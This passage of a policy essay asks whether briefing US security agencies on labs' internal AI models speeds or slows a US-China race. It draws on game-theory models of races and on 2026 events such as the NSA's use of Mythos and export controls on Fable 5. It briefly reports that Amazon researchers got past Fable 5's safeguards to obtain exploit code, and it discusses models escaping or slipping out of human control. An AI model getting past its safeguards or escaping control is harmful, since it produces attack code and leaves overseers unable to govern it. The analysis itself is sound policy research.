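State leaders have armed forces and may fear for their country's survival if it falls behind, whereas a lab would lose customers. Herd sees advantages in government control but expects it to create a race between governments "with a history of distrust and occasional warfare".

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that the NSA has standing access to a US lab's best internal model. The NSA may be using it to repair American networks, but to Beijing this would look much like preparing to attack Chinese ones, because the same model finds flaws in both. Cautious Chinese officials would plan for the worse possibility, perhaps by giving their own military access to Chinese labs' models. Washington officials would then cite that as a reason for more access. This is a security dilemma, and it can start even if neither government wants a race.

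Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI abilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. A government might attack because it wrongly thought a rival was about to gain the means to disarm it.

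In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Even if Kreps is right, a secret briefing to the NSA would not provide the transparency she has in mind, because it would reduce uncertainty in Washington but not in Beijing.

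*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military AI. Giving an intelligence agency access to a lab's work moves that work closer to the military race. In *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, Richards and Arrington (2026) think people already view the most advanced AI as a strategic national asset rather than as commercial software.

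The harm closer ties could do depends on how hard China is already working towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to build it. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have built and promoted almost all of the story that it is. If they are right, American moves could start a race between states. But if Chinese labs are already working as fast as their chips allow, closer ties between the NSA and US labs might frighten Beijing without making Chinese labs much faster.

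### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who holds the beliefs that make people want their state to race others should want to avoid a race. They take those beliefs as given, and do not argue that superintelligence is near or estimate how hard it would be to control.

Katzke and Futerman say racing makes sense if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. To do that, it would have to improve military power too suddenly for other states to keep up and defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. The case for racing also depends on states putting their survival first and understanding what superintelligence could do. A government that didn't understand this would have no motive to race. Early visibility could help create the situation they describe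 by informing officials.

If China's leaders held the same beliefs, they might attack an American project before it was finished, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways around this:

- China might not realize what is at stake. But then the United States would have no need to race against it.
- The United States might hide the project. But spies could watch its data centers, energy use, supply chains and staff.
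- China might hold off because it expects to win. But this would require a very close race, in which the United States had no time to spare for safety.

Better security does not solve the problem, because China can keep up if it can steal American research and has more reason to attack if it can't. Moving the work to one heavily guarded site would also give China a single target.

Suppose the United States avoided war and finished first. A system that could overpower every other military would be a deadly threat to its makers if they lost control of it. They would have had little time to learn how to control it, since only very rapid progress could produce a decisive advantage. If they did keep control, the few people in charge, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. That would make a coup much easier, and Americans could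 lose the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and would rather race if the other races. Their illustration uses these payoffs, arranged to match that definition, with the US payoff first in each pair:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
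| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that China will do the same, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma it should race whatever China does. (If the chance that China holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 1/9.) Because this threshold is so low, Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

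The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the United States would need to see a better than even chance that China would hold back. If it were more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. Much of Katzke and Futerman's disagreement with people like Aschenbrenner is about this payoff. Aschenbrenner thought a country that won alone could make itself safe, while Katzke and Futerman expect it to face war, loss of control or tyranny.

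Another of their examples shows why the content of a briefing matters. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. If a briefing raised only its estimate of the risk of losing control, to 25%, it would hold back. If the briefing instead raised its estimate of the risk that China will build superintelligence to 30%, it would have even more reason to race.

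Real governments might not behave as the paper supposes. A government might believe in AI's power enough to fund it, but not enough to worry about losing control of it or provoking an attack. It would then race despite those risks. A short briefing on an impressive model could easily leave officials half-convinced in this way.

War may also be less likely than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Until then, officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them careless about losing control but also less inclined to start a preventive war. Early visibility could lead them to take superintelligence seriously, making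 them more careful about losing control but also more willing to attack.

A treaty may also be hard to verify. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI, because it would need enormous data centers and would not yet be part of the economy. They rely on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about which technologies states can control. But in the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often identical. The self-directed research model would be hard for inspectors to identify, because a lab could run it on the same chips that serve its customers.

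### Would a large lead remove the pressure?

People who want a large American lead can accept much of this but reply that the pressure comes from a close race. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Davidson and Hadshar say a faster American project could reduce racing for the reason Aschenbrenner gave, but they list ways this might fail. China might speed up too, try harder to steal model weights, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if the government had justified the project by the need to beat China, it might find a pause harder to defend politically, even with a bigger lead. They can't say whether combining Western efforts into a single project would increase or decrease racing.

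*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the lead argument. In its mathematical model, two states choose whether to race or pause, and they are most likely to race when they are almost level. But even when the gap is wider, the state behind sometimes keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake, while the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway. A trust dilemma is only one of four possible situations in the model. In another, neither state will leave the race because both fear losing more than they fear catastrophe.

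Aschenbrenner thought a losing China would accept American terms, and Katzke and Futerman think it might attack. In the closest precedent, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, the Soviet Union neither accepted American terms nor attacked, but built its own bomb. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, argue that the resulting arms race brought the United States closer to destruction than at any other time in its history.

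As *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* observes, advocates of a lead more often say that China would race whatever the United States did than that a lead would be worth provoking China into a race. If China would race anyway, most of the downside of going faster would disappear, but that claim needs its own evidence, and Rendall and colleagues dispute it.

James Fearon, in the RAND collection, doubts that any lead in AI could be decisive. A country can protect its nuclear weapons with decoys and by moving them unpredictably, and an attacker could never rehearse a strike that had to destroy them all. If he is right, a country would gain much less by winning the race, and its rivals would have less reason to start a war. But governments that believed otherwise could still race and lose control of the AI they built.

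In *Winning arms races*, Gwern asks what the winner would do. It might license the technology to China to buy it off, or have a year of rapid growth until Chinese systems arrived. Gwern wants people who favor racing to name their plan and say why a future government would carry it out. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on someone in Washington choosing to use the lead to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

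### If states will notice anyway

All four fears are somewhat less compelling if governments will find out about powerful AI whatever the labs do, and Herd thinks they will. AI has been improving fairly steadily, so there should be plenty of evidence before AGI arrives. National security staff, whose job is to think about the balance of power, are likely to take it seriously before politicians do. States tried to control nuclear weapons, missiles and cryptography once they understood their importance. By Herd's account, they slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missiles moderately, but failed to slow the spread of cryptography.

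Herd imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading lab and politely asking to follow its progress. It would be "nothing official", but the lab's managers would know that the government could use the law against them. Herd, who claims no expertise in law, relied on AI chatbots for the view that existing US laws are broad enough for this, so that part of the argument is weak. The prediction that officials would take an interest has held up much better. By October 2026, Conner was describing a de facto licensing system for AI models. It is too late to keep the US government from noticing AI in general, but it may still learn about a particular internal model early or late.

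Herd thinks that if governments are going to take control at all, they have a strong reason to do it early. Once many companies and countries can build AGI, any one of them might deploy it recklessly or use it to attack. A government that acted sooner could keep the number of builders small. Herd also thinks governments are usually more patient than companies, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even while they competed.

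Critics can answer that a state can notice a technology without taking charge of it. Davidson and Hadshar reject the idea that centralization is inevitable. If they are right, what labs tell agencies, and which agencies they tell, can still affect how much control the state takes. Even if the NSA would learn about the research model a year later anyway, a briefing now gives it an extra year to ask for the model, argue for more funding and alarm its counterparts in Beijing.

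Officials might also draw a different lesson if they learned about frontier AI later. An early demonstration mostly shows them what a model can do. The danger would be harder to overlook if they first paid attention because a model had escaped or caused serious damage. But this is a poor reason to keep quiet, since the accident might be too large to recover from, and officials could still respond by demanding a stronger American model to defend against the next one.

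Landau-Taylor's argument gives critics little reason to prefer late notice. He sees no reason to think delay leads to wiser decisions, because he believes American institutions are getting worse. His doubt that superintelligence is coming soon looks much weaker than it did in January 2025, but if he is right about institutions, a government that learned late would handle the news no better than one that learned early.

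Herd says only that government control "may be the best of a bad set of options", and does not claim to know whether it would be good. Early notice looks better to someone who worries more about many developers building AGI with no one to restrain them than about two governments that distrust each other racing to build it first.

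## What mathematical models of races say about information

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races, between labs or states, in which a careless winner harms everyone. These models help answer whether racers take more or less care once they know how far along their rivals are, though they can't predict what an NSA official would do with a briefing.

### A race between teams that can cut corners

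*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

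A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how bad the team thinks it is for a rival to win. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so the weakest team can always overtake a fully careful leader that way if μ is 0.5, but rarely can if μ is 10.

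Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing its choices while the others kept theirs.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*).

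With private information, each team knows only its own capability. A strong team will probably win, so it has more to lose from a disaster of its own making and takes more care. A weak team can win only if all the others are weaker, and it takes less care in order to beat rivals of similar strength.

With open information, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by accepting a safety level just below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so it won't challenge as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if the gap is larger than *e*.

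| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

For two teams and μ = 1.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

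| What teams know | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% |
| Own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but the order of private and open information reverses between them. At *e* = 1, a team with private information sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger of two teams has an average capability of 1, so the winner's safety averages 0.5. With open information, the leader's safety equals the gap, which also averages 0.5, but the risk is slightly above 50% because safety can't exceed 1 even when the gap does.

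Halving the enmity raises safety by a third when information is private, because teams then set their safety at their capability divided by 1.5 instead of 2. When information is open, halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety, up to the ceiling, and makes 44% of races completely safe.

A leader that can see its rival knows when that rival will give up, and a less hostile rival gives up sooner, so the leader can relax. A weak team that can't see its rival has to allow for an opponent of about its own strength, so it doesn't relax even if the real one is much weaker. But if the two are bitter enemies, the runner-up gives up only when it is far behind, and seeing it close by pushes the leader into recklessness. For two teams and μ = 1.5, seeing the rival becomes more dangerous than not seeing it when enmity rises above about 0.85.

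Low enmity alone doesn't make openness safer. If μ is 3, so that capability matters more, moving from private to open information roughly doubles the risk, from 15% to 30% at *e* = 1 and from 8% to 16% at *e* = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a dangerous race requires every team to be weak under private information, but only requires the top two to be close under open information. As μ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close.

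Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, though they acknowledge an exception when capability and enmity are both low. Their safest case, in which teams know nothing, no longer applies. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, because researchers knew what resources they had but not which approach would work. Frontier labs now measure their own models constantly, so their information can only be private or open, and in the example with μ = 1.5 the danger differs by only two or three percentage points between the two.

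### When the leader might still lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Journal of Conflict Resolution). They model a race between two states and add a number *m* for decisiveness, or how surely a small lead in performance wins. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows it approaches the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. At *m* = 2, a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 73%. At *m* = 6, those leads win 65% and 95% of the time.

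In their main example (*e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44), open information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard is unlikely to win and the leader is unlikely to be overtaken, but states that learn they are level may cut safety drastically to get ahead. Cutting safety is worth the danger only if a slightly better score makes victory much more likely. When luck plays a large part, even states that know they are level cut safety less, and the reduced competition between states that are far apart matters more.

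The case for secrecy is also weak at the other extreme, perfect decisiveness, which Armstrong and colleagues' formulas assume. With the same enmity and μ, the formulas give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is private or open.

Anyone applying this to AI has to guess *m*, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is probably decisive if its participants expect fast progress and are sure of the main technical facts. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take and had begun to conceal their work. By this test, the AI race has probably become more decisive since the article appeared. The article warned against hype about human-level AI, citing experts who thought it was decades away, but that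 reassurance is out of date.

Decisiveness concerns only whether the racer who is ahead now will finish first. It is easy to confuse with the size of the prize, but a race could have an enormous prize and still be decided by chance. Aschenbrenner's belief that a lead of a few months could settle a war is about what the loser would suffer, so it belongs under enmity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information might have prevented this. After Sputnik, by contrast, the United States could see that it was slightly behind, and it hurried. These cases show that both effects can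 happen, but the modelers chose the cases themselves, and other explanations fit them too. Like Khrushchev's boasts, a lab's written report to an agency is a claim that nobody can check, so it doesn't create open information.

Two further results make openness look less safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Stafford and others, a wider gap between states lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, so enemies who discover that they are far apart may not relax. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a laggard waits to catch up before using a risky technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak.

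A lab that is behind can also cause an accident, such as letting a dangerous model escape. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, while Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's contribute a share of the overall safety. Each racer then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, which tempts it to take fewer. When enmity is below 1, weak racers also have a reason to take more care, since their choices now matter even if they lose, but the temptation to take less is stronger, so the risk of disaster rises. In the two-team example with *e* = 1 and no information, the risk rises from 25% to 62.5% if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally.

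### Telling an agency in confidence

Neither model includes a government that observes the race without competing in it. If a lab tells the NSA about an internal AI model and the news goes no further, the racers learn nothing new and the predicted risk doesn't change. Someone who cites *Racing to the Precipice* against briefing a security agency therefore has to explain how the news would reach a rival or lead the government to join the race.

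A leak would move the race from private towards open information. In the two-team example, this raises the risk from 50% to 52% at high enmity and lowers it from 33% to 30% at moderate enmity. With μ = 3, it doubles the risk. Real leaks are usually one-sided, and the formulas don't cover that case. For example, Chinese intelligence might learn about an American lab while the lab learned nothing about China.

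*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a decision closer to the one facing the managers who have the self-directed research model. In the paper, a lab has proof that a capability is dangerous and can publish a warning that lets defenders fix the weakness. The warning contains nothing about the lab's progress. But more advanced projects find dangers more often, so a rival that reads the warning may infer that it is falling behind and speed up.

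Labs with the most valuable leads lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they are less likely to publish proof of a danger. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with such proof publish it, compared with 28% of other labs, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If labs are paid enough to publish, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the risk of an accident is higher than if labs could not publish warnings.

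Ding then lets labs report to defenders in confidence. If this is the only channel and it never leaks, the rival learns nothing and keeps to its planned pace. If labs can choose between the two channels, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, even though the confidential channel reaches fewer defenders. This is because if the rival sped up after every public warning, all the advanced labs would report in confidence, and only labs not worth racing would still warn in public. More labs of both kinds report, and the reduction in accident risk grows from about 0.02 to 0.16 percentage points. These figures are tiny because of the inputs Ding chose, so the sixfold improvement matters more than the absolute numbers.

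This is the best formal support for telling an agency early and quietly, but it depends on who receives the report. The defenders in Ding's model only repair things. They never ask for the AI, use it against a foreign network, or press the lab to build the next one. An agency that did any of these should be modeled as a racer or a racer's sponsor.

### If the government joins the race

If early visibility led Washington and Beijing to take over AI development, two states would replace five competing firms. Firms probably have less enmity than states, because a firm that loses one year can still sell products the next. With enmity *e* set at 0.5 for the firms and 1 for the states, open information, and μ = 1.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows the takeover lowering the risk of disaster only slightly, from about 54% to 52%.

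The two risks are almost equal because two large changes nearly cancel out. Reducing the number of racers from five to two, with enmity unchanged, would cut the risk from 54% to 30%. Raising enmity to 1 then brings it back up to 52%. The same calculation can therefore support concern about either a race between states or a crowded private race.

The result also depends on the number of firms at the start. If two states replaced four firms, the risk would rise from 48% to 52%, and if they replaced three, it would rise from 40% to 52%. The risk would also rise, to 60%, if a government started its own project alongside the five firms, even with no increase in enmity. So in the model, a state takeover lowers the risk only if it removes enough competitors.

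Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a compatible result for firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Above a certain number of competitors, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Consolidation or "cautious public entry" can help in some circumstances. The caution matters because critics of early visibility expect a government to enter in order to win.

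All these calculations hold enmity fixed during the race. In a security dilemma, enmity would grow as each state reacted to the other. If it could pass 1, meaning that each state would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, the figure of 52% for two states would be too low. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this possibility.

### Hidden models and promises to slow down

In the models so far, the race happens only once. Labs that compete for years can respond to each other, so they may be able to slow down together without anyone forcing them. Whether they can keep this up depends on how quickly each would notice the other speeding up again.

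*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a pause (0) to full speed (1). Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, which is slower than full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If each firm can see what the other is doing, both may keep to the pace of safety research, because each knows that if it sped up, the other would too.

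A firm can hide such a sprint while its model remains internal. Suppose rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a model, after a lag *L*. If a firm that does safety research progresses at a fraction *g* of full speed, a firm that secretly works at full speed gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. With *g* at one half and a lag of four months, the lead is two months.

The amount of secrecy the arrangement can tolerate depends on how dangerous the sprint would be. α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In the simple case, the yearly hazard of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

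- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a common pace at any lag.
- If it is at least (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain one at every lag.
- In between, they can do so only if the lag is short enough.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 0.4, β = 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.3 a year, the two cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2. If the hazard is 0.11, the longest lag the firms can tolerate is about six months. If it is 0.15, the limit is about three years. The inputs are invented, but they illustrate how firms that see barely enough danger to justify restraint can tolerate little secrecy. Even with almost no lag, racing is also an equilibrium at this level of danger, so transparency allows restraint but does not ensure it.

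Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator inside the lab could shorten the lag. An NSA analyst who saw the internal model would shorten it only if the rival lab heard something as a result. The rival lab wouldn't need test scores or technical details. A trustworthy statement that its competitor was still keeping to the agreed pace would be enough, and a government could provide this without revealing what either lab had built.

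Faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for too long before its rival followed. No such equilibrium exists when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped.

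In the same study, each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is very low, the firms always race. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster, and faster detection can at first rule out stopping immediately. This is because each firm would like to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and faster detection makes waiting more attractive. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes even faster. A moderately fast monitoring system could therefore do worse than a slower one, at least when trust is intermediate.

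### What a referee would change

Advocates of restraint want early visibility so that someone with power over all the racers can set a common pace. These models include no such authority, but one is easy to add to Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the authority made every team choose complete safety, each team's score would fall to *c* − 1. The same team would win as in the races with private or open information, the risk of disaster would be zero, and no team would be worse off on average than without the authority.

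In these papers' models, "open information" means that everyone knows how capable each team is. A referee would also need to know how careful each team is and be able to punish the careless ones. Benchmark scores measure capability, so an agency that received only those would lack the more useful information about how careful each team is.

A referee would also have to control every racer, and the US government controls only American ones. In the earlier example of two states with *e* = 1, μ = 1.5 and open information, a referee that held one state to complete safety and left the other unrestrained would cut the risk of disaster from 52% to about 19%, because the unrestrained state can usually win while keeping most of its precautions. But that state would then win 94% of the time. At this level of enmity, the restrained state values only winning safely, and its chance of doing so would drop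 from 24% to under 6%.

A briefing might persuade officials to accept restraint by changing their view of the danger, but the models give conflicting results on whether that would work. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of a disaster doesn't affect the decision to wait or deploy, because it enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out. This result holds only if a racer expects the same disaster whoever goes first. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an extension of their own model, find that states take more care when they are more concerned about a disaster, but that even a very concerned state will cut corners if its rival doesn't share that concern. On their account, a frightening briefing in Washington would do more good if officials in Beijing had heard something similar.

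The numbers from these models are weak evidence. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a winner who takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and in their example with *e* = 1 and open information, the winner's safety averages less than a half. Roussel and colleagues, who model the chance of winning with the same kind of curve as Emery-Xu and colleagues, set the safety of a racing state at 0.85. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to change their minds too much because of any one model, including their own, and to check its assumptions against real races.

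## What US agencies did in 2026 once they could see

Between April and December 2026, US officials saw several frontier models before the public did, and reporters and the labs have described much of what happened next. These episodes are the best direct evidence on whether giving agencies an early look slows a race or speeds it up, but much of that evidence comes from unnamed officials or from labs that want customers to trust their products.

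| When | What officials knew | What they did | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in critical software | Began using it, and opposed wider access | May have slowed its spread to companies |
| May to June | The same | Withdrew a draft order and signed a weaker one | Cut the longest review from 90 days to 30 |
| By early June | How Mythos performed in the NSA's own hands | Reportedly took in about six Anthropic engineers | Helped the NSA use Mythos; effect on training unknown |
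| June 12 | Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Took Fable 5 off the market until July 1 |
| June 25 to July 9 | What GPT-5.6 could do, after a month of previews | Asked for a limited launch | Delayed general release by 13 days |
| Summer to December | Unreleased models were making progress against encryption | Reportedly asked for a pause in the research, and urged a move to new encryption | Pause unconfirmed; defenses sped up |
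| Undated | Unnamed models | Reportedly rejected or pulled back several | Unknown |

### Mythos in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April and offered it only to a limited group, because it thought the model's hacking ability made a wide release too dangerous. By April 16, Trump administration officials were already discussing how to deploy it inside the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days later, Axios reported that the NSA was using it, although the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was trying to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk". Axios also reported that by the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance that would let other agencies get around that designation.

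The White House was less keen for others to have the model, and opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to roughly 70 companies and organizations, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. One possible reason was security, since unauthorized users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The Wall Street Journal, which they cite, reported another reason, that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more customers without affecting the government's own use. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). By early June Anthropic had announced that it would offer Mythos to 150 organizations in 15 countries, so any delay the White House caused lasted only a few weeks.

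If the Journal was right, officials tried to slow the spread of a model partly so that they could use more of it themselves. Critics of early visibility would expect this, but they would also expect officials to push for the next model sooner, and none of these reports describes officials doing that.

### A shorter review, for fear of China

Mythos also made officials more willing to consider rules. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). By May the White House had drafted an order with a review of up to 90 days. President Trump withdrew it hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China's. The version he signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days for review.

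The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites media reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, was instrumental in stopping the draft. Sacks dropped his opposition once the review was shorter.

Worry about the race with China clearly weakened a measure that could have slowed releases, by shortening the review from 90 days to 30. But that worry predated Mythos, and seeing Mythos helped persuade officials to create the review, so this isn't quite what critics of early visibility predict. The practical loss was also limited, because compliance was voluntary in both versions and a lab could keep training during either.

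### Anthropic engineers at the NSA

Shortly after Trump signed the order, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to guide the agency's use of Mythos and adapt it to "specialized applications", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The report linked this work to offensive operations, meaning breaking into other countries' networks. It gave a reason common in arms races, that adversaries would surely use such models too, so the United States needed an early advantage.

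The Financial Times' sources thought Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. But TechSpot notes that it is unclear whether the engineers were helping with live operations or whether the NSA was using Mythos in any. The Decoder's headline, "Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops", goes further than the report it summarizes.

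If the report is accurate, the NSA did become a user of these models as well as a tester. The agency, whose director now decides which models the order covers, was adapting one of them for its own hackers about two months after Anthropic announced it. This is good evidence of militarization but weak evidence of faster AI development, because a handful of engineers were customizing a model that Anthropic had already built. These accounts don't show that the NSA's needs changed what Anthropic trained next, or that other labs hurried to offer the agency something better.

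### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organizations working on cyber defense. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards before the launch.

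Three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. It couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, reported that the findings made the White House worry about China's access to the model.

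Anthropic thought the danger was small. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the Amazon technique gave China nothing it couldn't already get from a Chinese model.

Anthropic then trained another safeguard, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

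This was the most forceful slowdown of the year, but early visibility did not cause it. Officials had helped test the safeguards, and the launch went ahead. They acted only after another company tipped them off about a model already on sale. Anthropic then promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and significant computing power for government testing and research. In this case restriction led to more visibility, the reverse of what advocates of early warning describe.

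The order may also have affected research, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and so could have kept some researchers from using the company's best model. Anthropic did not say in either of its statements how much this mattered. If it mattered a lot, the order may have been the closest the government came in 2026 to slowing research across a whole lab, though as a side effect of a rule about nationality.

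### GPT-5.6 and a 13-day wait

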